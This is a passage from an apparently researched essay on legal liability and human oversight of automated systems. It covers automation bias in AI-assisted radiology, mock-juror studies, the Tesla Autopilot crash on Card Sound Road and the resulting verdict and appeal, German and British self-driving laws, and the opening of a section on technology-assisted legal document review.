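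Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and inexperienced ones 79.7% and 19.8%.

These gaps are too large to apply directly to a hospital. The AI was fake, no patient depended on the answers, and a clinic would soon stop using a system that got 12 of 40 mammograms wrong. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the figures of around 80% show how they did with good advice, not how they would have done alone. The experiment does show that long experience reduces the problem but does not remove it.

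The legal standard compares professionals with their peers, so if more than half of the ratings by very experienced readers are wrong when the software is wrong, a radiologist who followed bad advice can say that competent colleagues do the same. The patient may then struggle to prove carelessness or causation. A court could reply that the standard is what a competent reader ought to do, and that *Bolitho* lets it reject a common practice that has no logical basis. But judges seldom use that power, and giving in to a bias is hardly a practice that a body of doctors has considered and adopted.

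A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it, according to Sánchez. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' gaze settled less often and for less time on these cases. They coped much better with false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they maintained good specificity, meaning they still cleared most of the healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked.

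The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more software errors than a clinic would see. Its results are also compatible with MASAI's. Suppose that software overlooks 10 cancers in every 100. If the share of those 10 that readers catch falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about three more cancers. If the software's prompts help readers find an extra 5% of the other 90, they catch between four and five more. Screening improves overall, but a woman whose cancer was one of the three may still sue, and the average benefit to other women does not show that anyone read her mammogram properly.

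Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulging arteries. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a clean rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave a clean rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than when it came from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, so final accuracy was lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced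 doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

The readers most at risk seem to be inexperienced ones facing a false alarm and those of any seniority facing a scan the software has left unmarked. A hospital that wants genuine checking would have to put effort into the unmarked scans, where skipping that effort also saves the most time.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

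American juries decide many malpractice cases, so researchers at Brown University and elsewhere have asked members of the public to play jurors. Their first study appeared in NEJM AI in May 2025. Of 1,334 adults, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each version.

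| What the jurors read | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who missed something the software had caught than against one who missed it without AI. The difference was about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 or 14 for the cancer. It made no clear difference to the radiologist's defence if the software had missed it too. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, concluded in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that a radiologist might be worse off legally for missing something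 AI found than for missing it without AI.

The mock jurors' reactions do not match what is known about how radiologists fail. In the eye-tracking study, experienced readers handled false alarms well and did worst when the software left a cancer unmarked. The jurors, however, were harshest on the radiologist who overruled a flag. When the software and the radiologist both missed the abnormality, the jurors treated the radiologist much as if no software had been used, although the software's miss may have caused the radiologist's.

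In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team tested whether jurors judge a radiologist differently if they read the scan before seeing the software's result. The 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors needed to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a clot treatment that makes bleeding worse. The software correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, they read it unaided first and then again with the flag. With one reading, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) with two.

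According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants first read an instruction that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. The follow-up had no version without AI, so the nearest comparison is the 56.3% from the first study, which had different participants. That comparison suggests that reading the scan twice removed the whole penalty for contradicting the software.

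It is not clear why jurors gave credit for a second reading that changed nothing. The radiologist missed the same bleed twice, and the patient suffered the same injury. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but the radiologist in the story overruled the machine both times. Perhaps jurors thought that someone who reads a scan only after seeing a flag, and still finds nothing, has dismissed the warning. The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the flag, so it cannot show which one mattered.

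Reading the scan before seeing the software's result may well catch errors, and it would keep that result from shaping the radiologist's first opinion. But a radiologist who only glanced at the scan twice could gain the same sympathy from a jury, as long as the records showed two readings.

Older experiments concern treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested a worry among legal scholars that the law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice. In March 2020 they gave a representative sample of American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable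 doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the doctors' views may matter more there than the public's.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023–24 | German adults |
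|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020 American adults judged a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on AI advice slightly more favourably than one who ignored that advice and gave the usual dose. When the study was repeated, they no longer distinguished clearly between the two. They still thought worse of a doctor who rejected standard advice than of one who accepted it, but the gap had shrunk from 1.90 points to 0.71. The 248 German doctors were more lenient overall, but they also rated a colleague lower for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03). English judges decide negligence claims without a jury and with the help of expert witnesses, so the German doctors are probably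 a better guide to England than the American public.

### What these experiments cannot show

Jurors have a much harder task than people who read a one-page story on a screen. During a trial that can last for weeks, they hear experts contradict each other and lawyers cross-examine the radiologist, and then each juror has to persuade eleven other people. Even with the easier task, about a third of the participants in the 2020 experiment by Tobia and colleagues (693 of 2,060) failed questions about the story they had read. The researchers excluded these participants, but the results held when they were included.

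The stories also state that the abnormality was there, whether the software caught it, and that the miss caused the injury, all of which the parties would dispute. Tobia and colleagues point out that their experiment assumes harm and doesn't measure how often each choice leads to it. A doctor who expects the software to be wrong could still reduce the total risk of a lawsuit by rejecting its advice, because fewer patients would be hurt.

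A real trial might go worse for the radiologist than the stories suggest. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. It would be harder still if the software had drawn a box around the spot before the radiologist signed the report. Some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

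Researchers use invented cases because, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains, most malpractice claims settle in private and the others take years. The experiments are still useful in settlement talks, since both sides bargain over what they think a jury would do. They are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. Telling jurors the false-alarm rate, for example, cut support for the patient by 24 percentage points in the bleed case and by less than 6 in the cancer case.

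### What an error rate tells a juror

According to Bernstein, error rates have this effect because people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and they have more sympathy for the radiologist once they learn otherwise. An example shows why the rates surprise people. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have a brain bleed, and uses software that catches 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of patients without one.

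| | Software flags | Software clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No bleed | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flags are right, about one in 12, but a juror who hears that the software is 90% accurate may assume that a flagged scan has a 90% chance of showing a bleed. The software catches nearly every bleed, but healthy patients outnumber patients with bleeds by 99 to one, so false alarms from a small share of healthy patients make up most of the flags. Doctors make this mistake too. In Berz's example, 1% of a group of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram catches 90% of cancers with a 9% false-positive rate. A woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having cancer, but a doctor may tell her that she probably has it.

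Telling jurors that 99 of 108 flags are false helps the radiologist's case, because it shows that radiologists have to overrule most flags. Otherwise, a juror may take a flag as near proof and think that overruling it was reckless.

But the same table also supports the patient's case. A flagged scan has an 8.3% chance of showing a bleed, about 74 times the chance for a cleared scan, which is about 0.1%. Spending five more minutes on every flagged scan would take nine hours per 1,000 patients. That seems little time when nine of the flagged patients have a bleed and the next step may be a drug that makes it worse. A high rate of false alarms shows that overruling a flag can be reasonable, but not that this radiologist looked carefully before doing so.

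Jurors would also need to know how common the condition is. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had a bleed, the same software would produce 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, and would miss 10 bleeds among the 820 scans it cleared. Half of its flags and about 1.2% of its clearances would be wrong, which is close to the rates in the 2025 experiment. But if 10 in 1,000 patients had a bleed, a program that cleared every scan without analysing it would also be wrong about 1% of them. In the experiment, a 1% error rate among cleared scans reduced support for the patient from 50% to 34% in the bleed case, but that figure alone does not show whether the software works. In a real trial, the patient's expert could explain this.

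### Must a doctor defer to a more accurate machine?

The strictest standard would be that a radiologist should defer to the software whenever it has the better record. In a 2019 passage that Berz quotes, Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law will require using machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. Following the machine's answer seems a natural next step. If two readers answer the same yes-or-no question and one is right more often, it must also be right in most of the cases where they disagree. A doctor who always prefers their own opinion will therefore make more mistakes than one who always defers.

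The arithmetic is sound, but being right more often is a poor measure of what patients need. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the NHS. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, against 95.2%. If 10 women in 1,000 had cancer, the software would find one more cancer than the reader and raise about nine more false alarms, so the human would give more correct answers overall. Most people would probably accept nine extra recalls to find one more cancer, but that is a judgment about harm, which overall accuracy does not measure.

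Berz argues that accuracy alone does not justify requiring doctors to defer to software. One reason is that a doctor often cannot know how well the software works in their own hospital. The NHS evaluation supports this, because when researchers installed Google's system at 12 sites, the mammograms there differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold for calling something suspicious. Berz also worries about patients whom the training data underrepresents, such as racial minorities and people with rare conditions. Software that is better on average could be worse for them, and a duty to follow it would then harm them for the benefit of other patients.

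Berz also objects, less convincingly, that software that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular one, and would require the patient to show that the software's superiority was decisive for the doctor and patient in question. But English law measures everyone in a profession against the same competent practitioner, as Berz explains elsewhere, so a radiologist who is worse than average gets no allowance for it. Radiologists who believe they are better than the software may be right, but many will be wrong, and few have audited figures to prove it.

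Berz accepts that a duty could develop. The software would need regulatory approval and endorsement for the purpose from a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. The doctor would also have to be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the software made a recommendation. A doctor who then departed from the recommendation would have to give a reason beyond unease, such as evidence that the system performs badly on patients like this one.

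The condition about interpretation may do less good than Berz hopes. Software often comes with a heat map of the areas that most influenced its result, or a list of the most influential factors. Sánchez notes that such explanations are approximations that other software calculates afterwards, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A persuasive explanation may increase a doctor's trust in the software without helping them tell right results from wrong ones. If so, requiring explanations could make automation bias worse.

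How much checking a radiologist owes depends largely on whether a doctor and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI were the most accurate, because people and AI made different mistakes. Sánchez, however, describes a 2024 trial in which the machine did better alone. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Neither study involved real patients, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But if doctors keep discarding good advice, insisting that they use their own judgment will harm some patients.

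A full duty to defer, however, would remove the reason for having a reviewer. If radiologists are negligent whenever they overrule software that turns out to be right, the safe course is to agree with it every time. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists already have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst where the software sees probable cancer. Accepting the software's result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and facing blame if the software was right.

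A duty to respond to the disagreement would require less than a duty to obey the software. The radiologist would look again at the flagged area, compare it with the patient's symptoms and earlier scans, and ask a colleague if the stakes were high and the doubt remained. Berz suggests automatic referral to another person in fields such as cancer and emergency care, particularly where the software indicates high risk or low confidence. This works when the software flags an area, but not when it leaves a cancer unmarked, because then nobody knows there is anything to discuss.

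English courts may also hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. Berz cites *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), in which an employer had not carried out compulsory noise assessments, so the court viewed the worker's evidence of noise more favourably. Berz thinks a hospital could face similar treatment if it deletes its software's outputs or keeps no note of how the doctor weighed them. However, in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a missing call log did not count against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it.

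## How closely must a pilot or driver watch an automatic system?

A driver supervising automatic steering can't recheck the system's output the way a radiologist can look at a scan again, because the system constantly makes small movements of the wheel that take effect at once. At 62 miles per hour a car travels about 91 feet a second, so a driver who looks away for three seconds leaves the system unsupervised for more than 270 feet.

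The driver may also wait a very long time for a mistake to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its owner drives 100 miles a day. The owner would then drive for about 100 days between errors. Looking away would do no harm on nearly all of those days, so the owner would come to believe that it is safe. Attention also tends to fall during long, monotonous watches, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A system ten times as reliable might cause fewer crashes overall, but its owner would go ten times as long between errors and so have more time to lose the habit of watching.

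Automation bias is a problem for reviewers who do look at the output, but a bored driver may not look at all.

### Who has to keep watch?

Transport law has traditionally placed the whole duty on the person in charge. In the United States, the federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it. It makes no exception for when an autopilot is flying. Another regulation, 14 CFR 91.113, requires anyone operating an aircraft to watch for other aircraft whenever the weather allows.

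The international rules for preventing collisions at sea are more specific about instruments. Rule 5 requires a proper look-out by sight, hearing and every other available means, so radar does not replace watching and listening. Rule 7 requires crews to use a working radar properly and not to make assumptions from "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". A single radar echo gives another ship's position at one moment. To tell whether the two ships will collide, an officer has to observe the echo several times and work out how its bearing and distance are changing. An officer who glances at the screen once and assumes that the other ship will pass clear has broken the rule, even if the radar was working perfectly.

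A ship's officer often has minutes to make those observations and a driver may have a few seconds, but the standard for most cars with automatic steering is just as strict. The Society of Automotive Engineers classifies cars that steer and control their own speed under a driver's supervision as Level 2. The driver must keep watching the road, respond to hazards and decide when to use the system.

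A manufacturer cannot always avoid liability by blaming an inattentive driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that every fatal crash involving Autopilot had also involved a distracted driver, and that Tesla's strategy had been to blame the driver. That strategy worked in the first trial over a fatal crash. Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla said the driver, Lee, had been drinking and that nothing showed he had turned Autopilot on. The jury cleared the company on its fourth day of deliberations. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame between Tesla and the driver.

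### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S from his office in Boca Raton to his home in Key Largo, Florida, about 100 miles away. He was using Autopilot, Tesla software that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic. According to Marquette University Law School, he was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight. On Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road with few lights, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped the phone and reached down to get it.

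The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. McGee told the emergency operator that he "wasn't looking."

According to Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), McGee agreed that a driver watching the road would have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away. Even at 62 mph, that would have given him 11 seconds, plenty of time to stop.

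The car detected more than McGee did. It identified the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About a minute before the crash, a display message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The next alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual warning, which was of little use because McGee was looking at the floor. By then the car was about 150 feet from the Tahoe, and a car braking hard from 62 mph needs roughly 160 feet to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly.

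McGee settled with the victims. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate also sued Tesla in strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. Florida uses two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The second test is close to the Hand formula, with the cost of a better design as the burden.

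### Steering-wheel sensors and attention

For years Tesla checked on drivers by measuring torque, the slight twisting force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. Tesla's system treats enough torque as a sign that the driver has a hand on the wheel, and a hand on the wheel as a sign that the driver is watching the road. But an attentive driver with a light grip may not apply enough torque to register, and a driver with a firm grip may be looking at a phone. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) described McGee as feeling for his phone with one hand "while the other held the steering wheel", so his hand on the wheel was no evidence that he was paying attention then.

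At other times the sensor did detect that McGee's hands were off the wheel. The car then gave audible warnings, and if the driver ignored them it recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have given him another strikeout. But a driver could end the lockout by shifting into park and back into drive, and McGee frequently pulled over to do this and then carried on with Autopilot.

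According to evidence that the victims' lawyers put before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla recorded McGee's misuse of the feature but did not train him or significantly restrict his use of it. A hospital would similarly have trouble saying that it relied on human review if it logged 23 scans that its radiologist had signed without opening and then let the radiologist carry on as before.

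Alan Moore, an expert for the victims, proposed disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced disengagements. McGee had 23 in about 90 days, or three roughly every 12 days of use. If his habits had not changed between lockouts, he would have been locked out for about 7 days in every 19, which gives a roughly 37% chance that a lockout would have covered the day of the crash. That is below the "more likely than not" standard for a civil claim. The argument is stronger if losing the feature for a week would have taught him to pay attention. That seems plausible for someone who bought the car to help with a 100-mile drive, but nobody can prove it. Mary Cummings, the victims' other expert, thought that the changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot that day.

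### Roads the system was not designed for

Tesla told owners in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. But McGee could still turn it on where there were junctions, stop signs and pedestrians. Engineers call the conditions that a system can handle its operational design domain. A maker can enforce this limit by geofencing, which uses the car's location to block the feature everywhere else.

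In 2017, before Tesla built McGee's car, the National Transportation Safety Board investigated an earlier fatal Autopilot crash and recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not respond. The company says that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, later rejected the recommendations. But that agency's own investigation found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its strong steering and ease of use encouraged them to trust it. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

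The Board's recommendations are better evidence against Tesla than the agency's findings, because the recommendations came before the crash. The agency's findings led to a later recall, so they cannot show what Tesla should have known in early 2019. The recall also did not add geofencing. The agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, and counted 20 more crashes.

The manual's warning resembles the health insurer's "advisory" label in Wagner's example. In both cases the official instructions require careful human judgment, but the system makes that judgment easy to skip. Tesla went further in a commercial released before McGee bought the car, telling viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". Marquette University Law School notes that the footage was later revealed to be staged. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive,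 Elon Musk, said that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard any of Musk's remarks, and he did not think Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy the car. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. If 7% of the owners of a popular car believe this, a manufacturer can expect some of them to stop watching the road.

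### Could the driver be the only cause?

Before the trial, Tesla asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and it had strong evidence. McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely, and he knew that the car would not stop for stop signs. The victims' experts agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash and that in the last five seconds McGee was in a better position than Tesla to do so. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot.

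But McGee also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. This is consistent with his admissions, because a driver can know that a system ignores stop signs and still believe that it won't drive into a large object. Such a belief makes looking down for a phone seem less dangerous than it is.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the design claim go to trial because a product defect can be a legal cause of an injury without being the only or main cause, as long as it was a substantial factor. Judge Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent. The victims did not have to prove with certainty that he would not have reached for the phone anyway.

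This is a looser approach to causation than in the case of the careless radiologist, whose patient must show that a proper reading would probably have found the tumour. Florida law also requires the victims to show that the defect more likely than not contributed substantially to the harm. But other doctors can look at a scan to test whether a doctor would have seen a mark on it, while jurors can only use their knowledge of people, with help from experts, to judge whether a different car would have changed a driver's habits over three months. Those experts had no study of how often Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects.

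The theory that the car should have braked for the Tahoe was weaker. Moore never firmly concluded that the automatic emergency brake should have activated. Tesla said the brake was designed to stop the car hitting a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not the side of a parked one. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, ran crash tests to show that no car on sale in 2019 could have handled the situation. Bloom excluded the first set, in which cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph in daylight, because it was too unlike the crash. She allowed night tests at about 60 mph against a vehicle parked side-on. The test cars had their driver assistance turned off, which was realistic only if McGee's foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot, which the two sides disputed.

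### How the jury divided the blame

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) calls this the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Tesla refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

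The jury held McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, which confirms that he was still supposed to be watching. He had a good deal of control and did not use it, so he does not fit the term "moral crumple zone", which researchers use for a person blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. Tesla's third of the blame shows that a manufacturer that relies on human supervision may have to design for the way people actually supervise, particularly when its own records show them doing it badly.

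The percentages are a weak guide to future cases. Jurors do not have to explain why they chose 33% and not 15% or 50%, and they heard several theories of what was wrong with the car. Another jury could divide fault differently on the same evidence.

Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. It argued that the trial had been about Musk, other accidents and the company's handling of crash data, when it should have been about one car and one driver. It also pointed out that the jury had valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, although his lawyers had asked for $54 million. Bloom refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

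Tesla told the victims' lawyers that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. In a case about continuous supervision, this kind of data can be the only good evidence of what the machine detected and when, because the driver was not looking and the output lasted a fraction of a second.

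### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the case as pending on a page last updated in July 2026.

One dispute is about custom, as it was for the tugs without working radios. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three trade groups argue in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that geofencing, cameras that watch the driver, and braking for objects outside the lane were not standard in 2019, so ordinary consumers would not have expected them. A Florida statute requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product. At summary judgment, the victims argued that General Motors' Super Cruise already blocked drivers from using it on unsuitable roads. Tesla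 replied that no car had all the features the experts wanted.

Hand held the tugs liable even though there was no custom of supplying radios, so he would probably have sided with the victims about geofencing. A rival's working product is good evidence that a precaution was possible, and a careful driver would have lost nothing from geofencing on roads where the manual already said not to use the system. The same reasoning doesn't help the victims on braking because, if the tests were sound, no manufacturer had a system that could have avoided this crash. The Chamber also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for things that are not there and cause a rear-end collision.

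That difference could decide the appeal. Tesla argued in the trial court that it should get a new trial if any theory put to the jury lacked enough evidence. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, a weak theory about braking could undo a verdict that the stronger theories about monitoring and roads might have supported.

The two sides also disagree about how to describe the danger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that everyone knows distracted driving can kill, so Tesla had no duty to warn about it. At summary judgment, the victims argued that the risk was less obvious because Autopilot's name and marketing suggested that the car would make up for a driver's lapse. Both descriptions fit McGee, who knew he was supposed to watch the road but thought the car would save him if he didn't.

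Tesla and its supporters also say that the verdict punishes a company for adding a safety feature and will lead other manufacturers to leave such features out. That could happen, but a manufacturer could instead keep the feature and add a longer lockout or a geofence. Brett Schreiber, the victims' lead lawyer, told CBT News that the verdict reflected shared responsibility and was not an indictment of autonomous vehicles in general.

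Punitive damages may be the easiest part of the award for Tesla to reduce. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that strict liability requires no fault, while Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing proof of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The foundation relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages because the evidence indicated that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Electrek reports that state attorneys general have also filed briefs on punitive damages.

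As a fallback, Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and that the US Constitution allows no more than an equal amount in this case.

| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Cap of three times compensation | $42.6m | $127.8m | $170.4m |
| Punitive damages equal to compensation | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.2m |
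| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A company deciding how much to spend on monitoring its drivers would want to know which of these to expect. The principle that a manufacturer can share legal blame for poor supervision would still hold in all but the last.

### Laws that let drivers look away

Some legislatures have accepted that people will not watch a reliable machine for hours, and have changed the duty to monitor it. Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, lets a driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while a highly or fully automated system is driving, so answering emails could be allowed. The driver must stay awake and alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer operate as intended.

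Section 1a of the German law also requires the system to prompt the driver to take over, with enough time to spare. Autopilot's warning to McGee, 1.65 seconds before impact, would have fallen far short of that requirement. German drivers of Level 2 cars do not benefit from section 1b, so they still have to watch the road.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in protecting the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, that person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity covers only vehicles that the government has authorised. If the car issues a transition demand, a request to take control, the user has a limited time to respond and then becomes responsible again. A government-approved company is responsible for how the car behaves in self-driving mode. The Act received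 royal assent in May 2024, but ministers must bring most of it into force by regulations.

To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A manufacturer cannot meet that test by telling the driver to pay attention. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself without supervision, so a name like "Autopilot" would be risky for a car whose driver has to watch the road.

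## How do courts judge document review that no one has read in full?

In a large lawsuit, American lawyers may leave most of the documents to software that the government has not authorised, whereas a British driver may look away from the road only in a car that the government has authorised to drive itself. The lawyers choose the software, test it themselves and sign for the result. A judge seldom looks closely unless the other side can point to something that went wrong.

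Document review is part of discovery, the stage before an American trial when each side has to hand over the relevant material that the other side requests. The producing party searches its own files, and the requesting party sees only what it is given. The files can include years of email from dozens of employees. In 2012, a public relations company told a court that review would cost about $5 per document. At that price, reviewing a million documents would cost $5 million.

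Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies, "after a reasonable inquiry", that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. A judge must impose a sanction if the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification. For documents, the lawyer certifies having made a reasonable effort to ensure that the client provided everything it had that answered the request, according to an official note quoted in Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*.

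The rule doesn't require the lawyer to read each document. California's *Noland* rule requires lawyers to read every case they cite, but a company may hold millions of emails, too many for a lawyer to read.

### How the software sorts documents

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is software that sorts documents by relevance after lawyers have trained or instructed it. The lawyers first decide whose files to search and often use keyword searches to reduce the number of documents.

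In the older form of TAR, lawyers read a few thousand documents, called a seed set, and mark each one relevant or irrelevant. The software finds features that distinguish the two groups and uses them to score the rest of the collection, for example from 0 to 100. The lawyers read another batch and correct the mistakes, and the software scores everything again. They repeat this until further rounds hardly change the results. A newer form, continuous active learning or TAR 2.0, learns from each document the reviewers mark and keeps moving the unread documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue, so it has no separate training stage.

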